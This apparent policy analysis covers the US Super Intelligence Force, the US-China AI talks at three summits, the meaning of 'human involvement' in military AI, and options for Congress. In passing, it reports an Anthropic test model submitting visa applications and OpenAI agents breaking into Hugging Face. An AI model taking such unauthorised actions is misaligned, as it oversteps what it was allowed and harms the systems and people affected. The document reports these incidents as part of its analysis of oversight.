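Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and federal personnel director Scott Kupor. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* also lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, with David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. The group is supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

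The Force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October, which Stan says started a 120-day clock. Its report is therefore due around 12 February 2027 and hadn't appeared by early December. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, the first meeting divided up the work:

- Michael leads a committee on reporting and response, which will design ways for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.
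- Kupor leads one on critical infrastructure.
- Ferguson leads one on law enforcement and responsibility.
- Clayton and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, lead a working group on carrying out the Accord.
- Sacks leads a study of AI risks, including what Stan quotes as "model control and accountability".

The working group may already need a new co-leader, because Trump replaced the White House's cyber director after a series of technology outages, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

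The Force can coordinate agencies and recommend laws, but it has no reported power to license, inspect or stop a model. Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, so enforcement depends on existing laws. The first meeting didn't discuss new laws or rules. Clayton expects ways of governing AI to develop through dialogue, and points to risk management under the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve, but companies listen to those agencies partly because both can penalise them.

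Incident reporting is the Force's most useful task so far. In October its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. The warning went further than the law. Several states require reports of critical incidents, but federal guidance published the same week left reporting voluntary except where the law already required it. Under its charter, the Force is reportedly meant to consider whether laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards.

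Such a duty would also help abroad, because the US government can't warn China about an incident that an American company hasn't disclosed. The reported charter otherwise leaves out international work. It covers standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the dangers of too much regulation, but neither Hindustan Times nor UA.News' *Trump announces US Super Intelligence Force* mentions any provision on pacing or agreements with other countries.

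Democrats in Congress doubt that the Force will achieve much. Representative Lori Trahan complained that it lacks a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or just publicity. UA.News relays a Politico report that several influential Republican senators didn't know about the plan before Trump announced it.

### Refusals abroad

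The administration opposed international AI rules well before the companies asked it to lead. A November 2025 Reuters report, carried by Newsmax as *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025), noted that the United States had rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies. The report covered the South Korea summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies, where President Xi Jinping promoted the body that became the World AI Cooperation Organization. Trump met Xi just before the summit and then flew home, so he missed the session at which APEC approved a joint text on AI.

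Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, led the American delegation to the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the same month as the vote against the UN's scientific panel. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) summarises part of his speech as "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty". On this view, countries gain control over their own future by adopting American technology. This argument became harder to make in June, when Washington cut off foreigners' access to two American models.

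The United States chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2026, which gives it an unusually good chance to propose an international forum like the one Altman described. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20 Information Centre, 2026), a G20 document issued in North Carolina on 2 September, opens instead with productivity, industrial growth and small businesses. The G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, so the outcome of the US presidency of the group isn't known yet.

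Trump made his broadest statement at the next APEC summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* both quote him opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". He said the United States wouldn't allow it. He called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need careful management. According to Interfax-Ukraine, he took this position because he didn't want to do anything that might destroy the technology's potential.

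He didn't explain what makes a regulation "globalist". The word could mean only a UN-style authority, or any agreement that limits American companies. Taken literally, "anything to control" AI would also rule out the joint guardrails with China that he announced the next day.

### Three summits with Xi

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November, and AI became more prominent each time. After the Beijing summit in May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no date for the talks. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that the United States had issued no similar statement.

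Xi came to Washington in September, and this time the White House published its version in a fact sheet. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The fact sheet didn't make clear which incidents are serious enough for the channel, or what one government has to tell the other.

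The two sides used different names for the talks. The White House said both had agreed to say "super intelligence". China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement of 26 September, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. Reuters reported that Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the new term.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the incident channel before the September summit, gave the fullest account of the dialogue's aims in a speech on 10 November. He wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the governments to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command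 of the technology.

Comparing test methods could give the US and Chinese governments a common measure, which the network of AI institutes can't provide without China, but it wouldn't let either government check the other's results.

The incident channel still wasn't working by mid-November. Several claims emerged from the Shenzhen summit on the 19th about what the leaders had agreed, but the Chinese account supports only the most general of them.

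| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | No matching announcement at first | Agreement to hold government talks on AI |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an incident channel | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans involved in major military action, and "joint guardrails" | Preventing AI security risks and keeping AI under human control |

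The account of the military agreement comes from Bessent, who described it in a television interview the day after the summit. China's version is broader and vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua's report that Xi told Trump the countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". In the Chinese foreign ministry's account, Trump also called for cooperation on super intelligence, but the account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the ministry's account doesn't mention limits on military systems either.

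The evidence for US-China guardrails on AI comes from Trump's statements. On 20 November he told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", but nobody has announced what they would cover or when negotiations would start. He also told a Fox News correspondent that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails, so his position seems to have changed. The phrase "minimum guardrails" is less well supported. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) puts it in quotation marks without saying who used it.

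That day, the leaders did agree on a written text about another dangerous technology, nuclear weapons. According to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), they and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, issued a declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration included no new arms-control agreement, but it gave all three governments a shared text to cite.

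### What would human involvement mean?

Bessent described the military agreement in more than one way. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, that AI shouldn't be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no major operation should be launched without human involvement.

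These rules would have very different effects. If a commander approves an attack by a thousand drones that then pick their own targets, the attack satisfies the last rule because a human was involved in launching it. It probably breaks the first, because choosing each target is also a military decision. Centrum.cz raises the same problem of whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole.

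The looser rule would be easier for the Pentagon to accept. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* that Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Such a command could have a person start every operation and automate most of what follows.

Biden and Xi reached a narrower understanding in November 2024 that humans should keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is right, Trump and Xi extended the principle to conventional war. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how it would work in practice. Satellite images also can't show whether a person or a program approved a strike.

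The agreement also covers only military uses of AI, so American and Chinese companies could automate their research as fast as they liked without violating it.

### Rejecting the role or narrowing it?

The APEC speech, the UN vote and the message in New Delhi suggest that Washington doesn't want the role. On that reading, the talks with China are ordinary summit diplomacy, and the "joint guardrails" may never become a written agreement. KJZZ reports that the November trip as a whole produced more agreements to keep talking than concrete changes.

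The other reading is that Trump dislikes institutions and prefers to make deals with one person. In South Korea in 2025, he met Xi and skipped the meeting with everyone else, which fits this reading well. In Shenzhen he rejected global regulation in front of the APEC leaders and then discussed AI safety with Xi privately. He also told reporters that only the United States and China matter much in AI. Cui Fan, a professor of international trade in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks together with China while keeping its technological advantage.

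A bilateral deal has advantages for frontier AI. It could cover all six top-tier developers, since each answers to one of the two governments. Two leaders can also reach a deal much faster than countries can conclude a treaty. The approach has a precedent in the Basel bank-capital rules, which grew out of a deal between two countries.

But a deal made by phone between two presidents would still need someone to run it, with staff and money for inspectors, common tests and a procedure for disputes. If the deal isn't written down, either president can deny it, and their successors may not know what was agreed. It would also leave out the countries that host data centres and make chip equipment, even though the June suspension showed how badly allies can be affected by decisions they have no part in.

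The preference for narrow deals explains more of the evidence, because a government that rejected all coordination would have no reason to set up an incident channel with its main rival. But it explains only the milder kinds of coordination. The dialogue covers information and testing, and the military understanding covers use. Under either reading, the companies have little reason to hope for limits on the speed of development, which Amodei wants and Lehane at OpenAI accepts if safety requires them.

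Trump and Xi are expected to meet in Miami for a fourth time this year, and the outcome should provide better evidence. A working channel with a written definition of an incident would support the idea that Washington is building narrow but real coordination. Another announcement without a written text would make the talks look more like a substitute for it.

### The case for holding back

Trump's main reason is economic. He told Fox News that he was open to reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Frontier companies make up a large part of recent American investment, and a badly written limit could be expensive. This is a good argument against a long halt like the one Scher and colleagues propose, but a much weaker one against requiring incident reports or audits, which the companies signing the Accord have already promised to accept.

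Competition with China is the other reason. Trump said on 20 November, "Whoever wins SI wins," and Bessent said the United States must stay ahead. But Trump also says the country is leading "by a lot". If he is right, it could give up some of that lead for safety. If the lead is closer to the seven months Finke cites, the fear of falling behind makes more sense, but so does a joint limit, because neither country could be confident of winning.

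Bessent argued more specifically that American laboratories at the frontier are the best defence against cyberattacks from foreign models. Better models probably do help defenders find and fix weaknesses. Bessent also said that any AI-based attack comes from these foreign models, which he called predominantly Chinese. That was an overstatement, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI.

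He also argued that the military agreement has nothing to do with competition. That is mostly true of a rule about launching attacks, since both countries can follow it without giving up their research, though waiting for a person may slow an army somewhat. Pacing can't be separated from competition in the same way, because the two countries are competing over the speed of development. Shenzhen is therefore weak evidence of whether they could agree on pacing, which is the harder problem.

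The sovereignty argument appeals to more governments, many of which don't want a foreign authority deciding how they use AI. A US-led body could feel just as foreign to them as a UN one. Trump's other policies also make an American alternative less attractive. On 20 November he said he wouldn't allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he turned that into a rule, allies would depend even more on computers in the United States, and a joint project like Intelsat for AGI couldn't put half its data centres in other countries.

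### What could Congress change?

The Congress elected in November first meets on 3 January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it. One such bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring say includes many of the Accord's principles, such as internal risk management and independent outside evaluation. Congress could use it to turn promises that companies are free to abandon into legal duties with penalties.

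Congress could also settle questions that the administration has left open:

- It could require companies to report serious incidents to the federal government, which would give the channel with Beijing something reliable to carry.
- It could give the Commerce Department's testing office a permanent budget and the right to examine unreleased models.
- It could decide which agreements between competitors are exempt from antitrust law, or set a waiting period before a new model helps to build the next.
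- It could write the American half of the Shenzhen understanding into law. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June on human responsibility for military AI, and neither has passed.

The president could veto any of these bills, and overriding him takes two thirds of both chambers, so a law he opposed would need many votes from his own party. Public concern about AI may help, but the clearest message KJZZ reports from the midterms was that voters in both parties opposed the unrestrained spread of data centres. Members of Congress could respond with rules on electricity, noise or water that do not affect how companies train or test their models.

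Congress has less control over diplomacy. It can pay for research on verification, demand reports on the talks and attach conditions to chip exports, but it can't make a president negotiate. If the president signed a formal treaty limiting frontier AI, two thirds of the senators voting would have to approve it. An executive agreement could avoid that vote, but the next president could usually withdraw from it as easily as it was made.

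The Force's report is due about six weeks after the new Congress meets. If it recommends a legal duty to report incidents, members could write that duty into a bill that Trump might sign.
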